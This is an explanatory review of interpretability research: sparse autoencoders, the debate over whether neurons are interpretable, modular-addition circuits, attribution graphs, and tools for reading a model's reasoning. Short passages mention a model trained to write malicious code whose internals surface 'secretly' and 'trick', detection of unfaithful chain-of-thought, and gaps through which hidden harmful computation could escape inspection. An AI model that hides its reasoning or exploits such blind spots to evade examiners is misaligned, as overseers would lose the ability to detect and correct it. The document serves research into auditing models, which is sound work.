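If superposition is common, many neurons should be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things, and which things share a neuron should be largely arbitrary. But a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives other possible causes. For example, a network may have no more features than neurons but store them along directions that don't line up with single neurons.

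### How a replacement network works

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the overlap. It takes a vector of activations x from one place in the model, converts it into a longer list of features f, and rebuilds the original vector from that list:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vectors b₁ and b₂ to make this sum as small as possible:

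|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises active features, so most features stay at zero for any given token, and λ sets the balance between the two. Each column of W₂ is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction. Researchers usually fix the length of these columns, since training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the features and lengthening the columns. In one small language model, a sparse autoencoder split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including some for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

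A transcoder has the same form but imitates a step of the computation. Its input x is the input to an MLP, and it learns to predict the MLP's output:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

ŷ = W₂f + b₂

Training a transcoder minimises |MLP(x) − ŷ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …). Because a transcoder can replace the MLP, a researcher can follow connections from one layer's features to the next layer's. A sparse autoencoder only shows what the activations contain at one point.

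Features from either kind of training come without labels. To label one, a person or a language model reads the passages where the feature is most active and describes what they share. A common test of the description is simulation, in which a second model sees only the description and predicts the feature's activations on new text. The same procedure works for neurons. One automated pipeline described all 458,752 neurons in a version of Llama-3.1-8B, and its descriptions scored slightly higher than those written by people (0.61 against 0.55). The website Neuronpedia announced in *The Residual Stream* (2026) that it had published 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million explanations from its community.

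A label based on the passages that activate a unit most strongly can fit those passages perfectly and still miss most of what the unit does. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) found that the highest activations account for only a small part of a neuron's causal effect.

### The cat and the car

Nick Cammarata helped establish the view that neurons are tangled. In 2020 Olah, Cammarata and colleagues published *Zoom In*, which expressed optimism that people could understand even neurons that first looked inscrutable, but also introduced what became the standard evidence for superposition. In October 2026 Cammarata, now at Goodfire, withdrew that interpretation of the evidence in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he presents as a working hypothesis. Goodfire sells interpretability, so it has a commercial interest in models being readable. The Information reports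 that OpenAI discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

The essay reinterprets the neuron for cats and cars. *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), from the Chinese outlet DeepTech, reports that Cammarata re-examined the images that activate the neuron and its connections with other neurons, and concluded that it detects a sharp V shape that opens outward. Cat faces and the fronts of cars both contain this shape. Fox faces and some flames and jets of water also contain it and activate the neuron, while soft, rounded shapes suppress it.

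The neuron had looked meaningless because people sorted its inputs by type of object, but its activation depended on shape. Someone examining unfamiliar reasoning could easily make the same mistake, because inputs that seem unrelated under the examiner's categories may be related in a way those categories don't capture.

The opposite mistake is also easy to make, because a person with enough imagination can find something in common between almost any two things. Cats and cars share a V shape, but a car's headlights also look a bit like eyes. The flames and the rounded shapes help to separate these explanations, since flames have nothing like eyes. An explanation found after the fact gains support when it also predicts which new inputs will activate the neuron and which similar ones won't.

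Cammarata proposes that neurons usually acquire several meanings through "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's range grows from one meaning to a related one, and from there to others. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might call it polysemantic, because "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy", but the connection is clear to someone who has followed the neuron through training.

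If a network has too few neurons, superposition predicts that they should start to combine unrelated things, while recursive generalization predicts that they should cover broader categories. Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. According to DeepTech, neurons for curves at particular angles gave way to neurons for broader patterns, such as continuous curves and closed loops. This favours recursive generalization, at least in that layer of an image network.

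Cammarata also attributes some of InceptionV1's apparent disorder to its old design. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. In a network of the same size with a more modern architecture, trained on the same data, 99–100% were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained versions of the newer network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly interpretable.

### The estimate for language models

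In many current language models, a neuron's activation is the product of two weighted sums:

activation = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

Here x is the MLP's input vector, g and u are lists of weights, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The product can be strongly positive or negative. A positive activation adds the neuron's fixed vector to the residual stream, and a negative one adds the opposite vector. The two signs can have different roles, so Cammarata counts them separately and calls each a pole.

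In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata's team estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. The team doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. The essay reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. As DeepTech notes, these numbers shouldn't be compared directly, because the models, tools and standards all differed.

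The 90% depends heavily on what counts as one job. For instance, Qwen has a neuron for the Titanic that also activates, more weakly, on stories of other voyages and on technologies of the period such as steam engines. The examiner has to judge whether these count as the same job, and how weak an activation must be before it can be ignored. The neuron also seemed to have some unrelated jobs until Cammarata found that it was often responding where the next word was "boat". The labelling tool had missed this because it looked only at the preceding text.

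A blind test gives firmer evidence than the percentage. For each of 200 randomly chosen neurons, one AI agent wrote a description of the neuron. Another agent, with no access to the neuron, used the description to write some text meant to activate it and some text that was close in meaning but meant to leave it inactive. DeepTech reports that, among the descriptions the researchers could evaluate, 76% of the text meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the text meant to leave it inactive. The descriptions clearly contained real information about the neurons, though about a quarter of the positive predictions failed.

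### Testing neurons as units

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published the essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), which studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. An additional shared expert processes every token.

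For each token, the chosen experts in a layer contain 4,096 neurons. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 most strongly activated and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, rose by 2.9%. So most of these neurons contribute little for any given token, the same kind of sparsity that a sparse autoencoder has to be trained to produce.

They then traced how other components drive each neuron and how later components use its output. A neuron's activations often fell into groups, which they call modes, with different connections. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

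Finally, they tested descriptions written by AI agents in three ways:

- A model used the description to distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- A model used it to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. This repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the most that such a repair could achieve.
- A model used it to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

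The first test is the easiest to pass, because most random text has nothing to do with the neuron's topic, so the description "ships" might score nearly as well as "the Titanic". The simulation test is more demanding, but it covers only strong activations. The third test shows that the neuron responds to what the description names, though it may also respond to other things.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found neurons useful for tracing circuits. They report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features.

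Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel (John). In both cases the neuron adds "John" to the output. Its activations are negative, so it does this by adding the opposite of its fixed vector. An automated description of what activates the neuron did not mention John, so here too the inputs looked unrelated because the description used the wrong categories.

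Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, though a neuron could still add different concepts on different occasions. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the meaning stayed roughly the same across most of them. Facts were spread over several neurons, and they usually had to change many of them to make the model get a fact wrong. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. In *Part 2* (2026), they found that neurons can also detect harmful text, though usually less well than trained classifiers.

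### How much is left to read

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a group posting as inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models. They allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many. The same pattern appeared in all four families of models that don't use mixture-of-experts layers.

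| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

For an examiner who wants a complete account, the number of obscure neurons matters more than their share. If 2–4% of the neurons that the largest Gemma model needs for each token were as obscure as those left over in Cammarata's audit, that would be about 6,000 to 11,000 neurons per token. Nobody has shown that the percentage applies to Gemma, but even a small unexplained share of a large model could include enough neurons to carry out a computation that nobody has noticed.

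The group also found that Goodfire's figure of 7.8% leaves out the shared expert. With the shared expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together would lower the share needed to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorted the tokens before the neurons processed them. The group has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

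Several researchers think the essay is too optimistic. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises their comments from a report in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata acknowledged that some people had taken the claims too far, and that researchers still don't know how much combinations of neurons matter.

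Potts's objection is somewhat weaker now, because the companion paper appeared three weeks later with experiments. Hilton's is harder to answer. The 0.01% figure is best read as a rough judgement, since there is no agreed way to measure what share of a model people understand. But it could be right even if 90% of the neurons had labels. In the largest Gemma model, the 286,000 neurons that matter for one token form about 41 billion pairs, and labels don't show which pairs interact or what they compute together.

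The blogger testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody knows whether the techniques work on the leading labs' models, whose architectures aren't public, but thinks at least some of the work should transfer.

### The case for learned features

Neurons exist only in the MLPs, whereas a sparse autoencoder can also read the residual stream, where superposition is more likely. In GPT-J, for example, all 458,752 neurons write to a stream only 4,096 numbers wide. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that transformers working near full capacity compress features in the stream but not in the neurons. Linsefors reasons that compression everywhere would cause too much noise, and that the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. If this is right, an examiner might read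 neurons inside the MLPs and learned features in the residual stream.

Some researchers question whether neurons are good units, even inside the MLPs. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe each neuron as contributing to several features, in ways that depend on context. Learned features are meant to separate these contributions. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an older image network, explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder for people to understand than ones based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. This result may not carry over to modern language models.

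The main drawback of learned features is that the examiner reads a second network, which reproduces the first one imperfectly. In a post in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) proposed expressing this error as lost training compute. Bushnaq wrote that when the output of one of the best sparse autoencoders then available replaces the residual stream at a single layer, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Tracing a circuit requires such replacements at several layers, which may increase the error. Nanda replied that the right curve for converting loss to compute is hard to find, and that sparse autoencoders might still be useful.

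Goodfire's 2.9% rise in loss also looks larger when measured in compute. If a model's loss is 2.0, and 1.7 of that is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable, a 2.9% rise adds 0.058, nearly a fifth of the remaining 0.3. If that remainder shrinks by about a tenth with each doubling of compute, the rise undoes between one and two doublings. This is still a smaller reduction in effective compute than Bushnaq estimated for a sparse autoencoder at one layer, though the models differ and the estimate is from 2024.

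A small average error can also hide a large gap in coverage. Bushnaq points out that a sparse autoencoder might capture only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, and still raise the loss by only a fraction of a unit. An examiner looking for a rare harmful behaviour could find every learned feature harmless because the autoencoder missed the relevant one. Learned features can also change when someone merely rewords the input.

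Most replacement networks also assume that a direction in activation space stands for one concept and that distance along it stands for the concept's intensity. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) tests a version of this assumption. Hewitt trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was added to the model's activations. Two other vectors each steered towards one task, but their sum steered towards a third, unrelated one. These results show that a label that is right at one strength may be wrong at another, although they don't show that ordinary features behave this way, because Hewitt created the vectors on purpose. The same caution applies to neurons, because a neuron adds one fixed vector in varying amounts.

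Turner and colleagues note that even perfect features would have spurious connections between them, because they would have to pass information through the narrow residual stream. Two features that never occur together can appear strongly connected, as if they were parts of one mechanism.

### What a label establishes

A label that predicts a unit's activations on new inputs is good evidence that the model represents something close to what the label describes, but it rarely shows how the model uses that representation. For example, GPT-2 represents the months in a circle, which was easy to recognise even though the model couldn't answer calendar questions.

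How easy a unit is to understand is also a poor guide to how much it matters. DeepMind (2018) deleted neurons from image networks and found that easily interpreted ones, such as "cat neurons", were no more important than confusing ones. In preliminary work on learned features, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour. Two features with equally accurate labels can therefore have very different effects, depending on what they connect to.

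## Tracing how the units combine into an algorithm

After labelling a model's units, researchers still have to trace which units drive which others and work out how they work together to turn the input into an answer. They have done this almost completely for a few very small networks. In large language models, they can usually trace only part of the computation behind one token at a time.

### A network that adds with waves

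The clearest success with an unfamiliar method comes from a transformer that learned addition modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained this one-layer, 512-neuron network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. At first it memorised these and got the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the others right too, which showed that it had learned a general method.

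For each possible answer c to the sum a + b, the network adds up a few waves, roughly like this:

score of c = sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over several values of k

The calculation is easier to follow modulo 7. There, 3 + 6 is 9, which wraps around to 2. With three waves, the scores are:

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
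| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

All the waves peak at the right answer and largely cancel out everywhere else. The network for 113 uses five waves, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single wave would barely separate the right answer, which would score 1, from the closest wrong one, which would score 0.998.

To get a + b inside the cosine, the network needs to combine the waves for a and b. According to Nanda and colleagues, it uses the trigonometric identity for the cosine of a sum. In their account, the network stores the sines and cosines of each number in its starting vectors, and the attention heads and the MLP then multiply them. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected that GPT-J uses the same step but could not isolate it.

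The first clue to this method was that activations throughout the network rose and fell regularly as the input numbers increased. A Fourier transform showed that the starting vectors used only six of 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the network relied on five of these. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, accounted for almost all of the weights connecting the neurons to the output scores. Along each direction, the formula for the sum of the two angles explained 93–98% of the variance in the activations.

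To confirm the method, Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of 433 neurons with formulas based on a single wave each, and the loss rose by only 3%. The network performed much worse when they removed any one of the five waves from the output scores, while keeping only those five waves cut the loss by 70%. When they deleted the ten directions from the MLP's activations, the network did worse than random guessing.

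Few explanations of a network are this complete. The researchers could run every possible input, and their formula accounted for 95% of the variance in the output scores. But the analysis took a lot of manual work, even for a tiny network with a single task.

It also showed that a network can change internally long before tests of its outputs detect the change. The wave circuit formed between about the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass through the data, while performance on unseen sums stayed flat. Performance jumped only later, as training removed the memorised answers.

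### Clocks and pizzas

Similar networks may add in a different way. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the method above the Clock, because it adds angles as a clock hand does, and describes an alternative, the Pizza, which places both numbers on a circle and takes the midpoint between them.

A clock face shows how this works. The midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint between 12 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4, since 16 o'clock is 4 o'clock. 8 and 8 also add up to 4, but their midpoint is at 8, opposite 2. Every pair that adds up to 4 has its midpoint on the line through 2 and 8, so a network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. For example, 1 and 7 have a different sum from 2 and 8, but both midpoints are at the centre. Networks compensate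 by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. In one network, a single circle gave 33% accuracy and three gave 91%.

The Clock and Pizza methods predict different output scores. A Pizza network should give weaker scores when the numbers are far apart on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in a network whose attention gave every token equal weight. When they isolated one of its circles, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. In a network with ordinary attention, the distance mattered much less, as expected for the Clock method.

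Many networks fitted neither description. By a strict measure, only about a third of the one-layer transformers that solved the task perfectly arranged the numbers in circles, as did 6–12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged them in lines or twisted curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms behind these arrangements for later study.

It is now doubtful whether trained networks use the Clock at all. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of networks, treating all the neurons that follow the same wave as a group. The supposed Clock networks had nearly the same disc-shaped pattern as the Pizza networks, and so did a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a Clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.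 Some of the same researchers had argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that these networks all approximate one algorithm, related to a theorem for identifying a number from its remainders.

The dispute is about how networks like Nanda's combine the waves for the two numbers, not about the finding that Nanda's network uses waves. It was still going on more than two years later, even though anyone could test the networks on every input. An examiner who correctly identifies the parts of an algorithm may still misunderstand how they fit together.

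An algorithm can also look disorderly because the examiner describes it in the wrong terms. Networks that had learned multiplication modulo a prime seemed to use every wave, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that these networks turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 4 = 3⁴ and 5 = 3⁵. Multiplying 4 by 5 then means adding the exponents to get 9, which is equivalent to 3 because the powers repeat every six steps. The answer is 3³, or 27, which is 6 modulo 7. When the analysis orders the numbers by exponent instead of size, only a few waves remain.

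### How to make an attribution graph

Large language models have far too many units for this kind of manual analysis. In 2025 Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which map the steps from one prompt to one output token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, illustrate them with a model that completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The procedure has five steps:

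1. Replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a transcoder whose features can write to every later layer. The copy is imperfect. For a small test model, it predicted the same next token as the original in only half of cases, on a test that left out easy predictions. The researchers therefore add error terms that make up the difference on the prompt they are studying. They also keep the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.
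2. Trace the connections backwards from the output. The strength of a connection is the first feature's activation times the weight between the two features, so an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contribute 2. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming connections.
3. Prune the graph, because even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Keeping only the most influential features typically removes about 90% of them and loses about 20% of the explanation.
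4. Group features that do the same job on this prompt. Three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but all that matters here is that it starts with D. The researchers do the grouping by hand.
5. Intervene on the original model. If the graph is right, suppressing the features for "Digital" should weaken the features that prepare the letters "DA", and it does.

The first four steps describe the replacement model, which might work differently from the original, so the graph is only a hypothesis until the researchers test it by intervening on the original. An experienced researcher can spot the main mechanism within ten minutes and usually needs one to two hours to work out the overall picture, though testing it can take longer.

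### How Claude adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024. The paper's graph for 36 + 59 shows how the model's two paths work. On the path that estimates the size of the sum, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. On the path for the last digit, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "lookup" feature for that pair, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

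The model needs the lookup feature, an intermediate step that recognises particular pairs, because a single feature can't detect a sum such as 5 directly. A feature adds up its inputs and activates if the total passes a threshold. If a single feature detected sums of 5, its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would both have to pass. But 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four inputs, so their totals have the same average, and at least one of them must pass as well. The feature would then also activate for a sum of 4 or 6.

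Ameisen and colleagues tested the two paths separately. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate of size mostly intact, so the model answered 98, as if both numbers had ended in 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The experiments support the division into two paths better than they support any exact account of how the model computes the digits.

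Researchers can test an arithmetic feature on every case. They recorded each feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When they had only passages of ordinary text, they wrongly concluded that the lookup feature for 6 and 9 represented sums ending in 5. This kind of mistake would be much harder to catch in a feature for one type of refusal, for example, because nobody can list every case.

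The lookup feature is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a list of references, it helped the model predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995. Adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year, so this is again a sum of numbers ending in 6 and 9. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature has the same function outside the original prompt.

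When the researchers asked Claude for its method, it described the one taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. They also traced the answer "95" in that conversation and found the same features as when the prompt was only the sum, so the model had not switched to the school method because a person was asking. Its description of adding 6 and 9 roughly matches the lookup, but the graph has an estimate of size instead of a carried 1.

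Ameisen and colleagues consider their graph broadly compatible with the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in other models, since both separate a number's size from its repeating digits. But some of Claude's features, such as one for numbers that start with 95, have no simple description in terms of waves.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. Even a successful graph is easy to oversimplify. In the example about the capital of the state containing Dallas, some features for Dallas promote "Austin" directly, so a researcher who reported only the path through Texas would describe a real mechanism but miss this shortcut.

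The error terms hide some of the computation. For Haiku, the replacement's average reconstruction error was about 22%. An error term affects later features but has no inputs of its own, so researchers can't trace the computation back past it. In one test, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Nearly everything in the graph at the disguised words was error, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal.

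The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved from one token to another but not why the model attended to that token. When Claude answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that it chose B because a feature marked B as the correct option. The graph doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct, because that part of the computation happens through attention. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts where this made the graphs "essentially useless".

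A graph normally includes only active features, though an inactive one can matter just as much. Claude has features for being unable to answer, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why Claude invents an answer, a researcher needs to know why these features were inactive, but the graph won't include them unless the researcher thinks to add them.

Each graph holds for one prompt, because the error terms and attention patterns come from that prompt. Comparing graphs is hard because a large transcoder often splits one idea into many narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. They can calculate prompt-independent connections between features, but many of these are spurious links between features that are never active together. For addition, they got a readable map by including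 only the features that were active on sums.

A graph may also describe the replacement model better than it describes the original. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to both models, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that finding nothing wrong with a model using their method would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe.

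### Newer ways to find circuits

Training a model with most of its weights forced to zero can make its circuits clearer and easier to trace. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trained language models this way and found that circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. When the researchers removed only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed, so the rest of the network couldn't do the task without it.

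*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in such models can be explained one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary models.

An examiner usually has to work with a model that someone else has trained. For such cases, the 2025 work on sparse models introduced "bridges", which convert an ordinary model's activations into those of a sparse model and back. A researcher could then study the sparse model as a stand-in, but would still have to show that it works the same way as the original.

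Parameter decomposition works on the ordinary model's own weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that it makes sense to look for a network's mechanisms there because training encodes them in the weights. The method splits the weights into many simple parts, which are trained so that they add up to the original weights and only a few of them matter for any given input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made this practical for networks slightly larger than the toy models of earlier work.

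By October 2026, researchers had extended the approach to a language model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports that the approach can produce attribution graphs and split attention layers into units with specific functions. This addresses one of the largest gaps in Anthropic's graphs, but the method will probably need improvement before it works on larger models.

Researchers can also build the graphs from a model's own neurons, as Arora and colleagues did, which avoids training a transcoder. *ADAG* (2026) automates more of the work. It traces circuits through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B, then uses a language model to describe what each group of neurons responds to and contributes to the output. The test cases include questions about state capitals and harmful medical advice.

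AI models are less reliable at judging which parts of a circuit matter. Anthropic gives the example of two features that both seem to represent green. When Claude had to name the colour of grass, suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", and suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature connects to features for colour codes, and suppressing it changed Claude's answer to a question about the code for green.

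The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar-looking features and asked it to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to change an answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.446 from the usual descriptions and 0.355 when it also saw the features' connections. An examiner who relied on such a ranking would still often pick the wrong feature. The ranking can help an examiner choose which interventions to try first, but it can't replace them.

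### Reasoning over thousands of tokens

An attribution graph explains one token, but reasoning models often write thousands before they answer. At one to two hours per graph, working through 5,000 tokens would take one person 5,000 to 10,000 hours, or roughly two and a half to five years of full-time work. The examiner would then have to connect the graphs. The missing attention computations would make this especially difficult, because a model uses attention to draw on what it wrote several pages earlier.

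Some researchers reduce the work by tracing only parts of the text. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds one graph for each written step. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens and combines the results into a graph for each sentence. Both rely on transcoders, so their graphs miss any computation that the transcoder fails to capture. They could also miss an important step that takes place at a token nobody selected.

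*GraphGhost* (2025) starts from a token in the answer, finds the earlier tokens that contributed to it, and then does the same for each of those. In one example, it follows the numbers in a calculation to the answer 14. The model in that example has only 0.6 billion parameters, and the paper doesn't claim to settle whether written reasoning matches what happens inside a model.

A long text is easier to cover by studying how its parts depend on one another. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) divides the reasoning into steps, removes them one at a time and measures how the probability of the later steps changes. Across four reasoning models and five datasets, this method predicted the models' behaviour better than other methods did, and the first and last steps had a special influence. But if two sentences contain the same fact, removing either one may change nothing,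 even though the model needs the fact. The method also can't reveal a step that the model never wrote down, because it traces connections between pieces of text, not between units inside the model.

Computing power limits this work too. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) examines written reasoning that may have no effect on the answer, in models with up to 26 billion parameters. It capped the models' text at 16,384 tokens. For most models, it analysed at most four samples of reasoning per question and left out samples that ran out of memory. Longer samples generally need more memory, so the results may be least informative about the longest reasoning, which is also the hardest for a person to check.

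## Translating activations into sentences

An examiner investigating odd behaviour often can't make an attribution graph for every token, and may not know which token to start with. Several newer tools turn an activation directly into words. The simplest return a list of single words, while others write a description or answer questions. These tools suit an examiner who has no hypothesis yet and wants to know what a model represents at some point. They reveal much less about how the model computed that representation.

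These tools matter more as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens, an older method, takes the matrix that turns a model's final residual stream into token scores and applies it to the stream at an earlier layer. It assumes that directions keep the same meaning from layer to layer, and in early layers the resulting words are uninterpretable.

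Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. They calculate how a tiny change in the stream at one layer would change the final stream, both at the same token and at every later one. A table of such rates of change is a Jacobian matrix. For each layer, they average these tables:

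J = average of ∂(final stream at token t′) / ∂(stream at this layer, token t)

The average covers every token t, every t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts. To read an activation h, the lens then calculates:

token scores = W × norm(J × h)

Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling and W is its output matrix. W has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so the result is always a ranking of tokens.

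Averaging over many prompts separates what an activation tends to make the model say from its effects in a single prompt. An activation for "rabbit" might raise the score of "white" in a question about an animal's colour, and of "four" in a question about how many legs it has. These prompt-specific effects should mostly average out, leaving raised scores for words such as "rabbit" itself.

When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed the words "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". Suppressing the representations that the lens reads left the model's writing fluent but impaired its more complex reasoning, so the model apparently uses them.

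The J-lens still returns mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. It also can't represent an idea that takes more than one token. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) works around this by generating candidate phrases from the text, deriving a direction for each, and ranking the phrases by how well their directions match the activation. The candidates could just repeat what the text says, so the method also checks whether the ranking changes when a different activation is swapped in.

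The original lens averages Jacobians with equal weight on every token position, though some positions contribute very noisy ones. Anthropic's improved version, the J++ lens, sorts the activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each and learns a weight for each, which in practice mostly means discarding the bad clusters. It also filters out spurious tokens and adopts a change to the backward calculation from the post *R-lens*, so that fewer errors build up on the way to the early layers. In Anthropic's preliminary tests, the J++ lens showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either predecessor. It still uses one matrix per layer, so it may miss information that the model stores in a nonlinear form.

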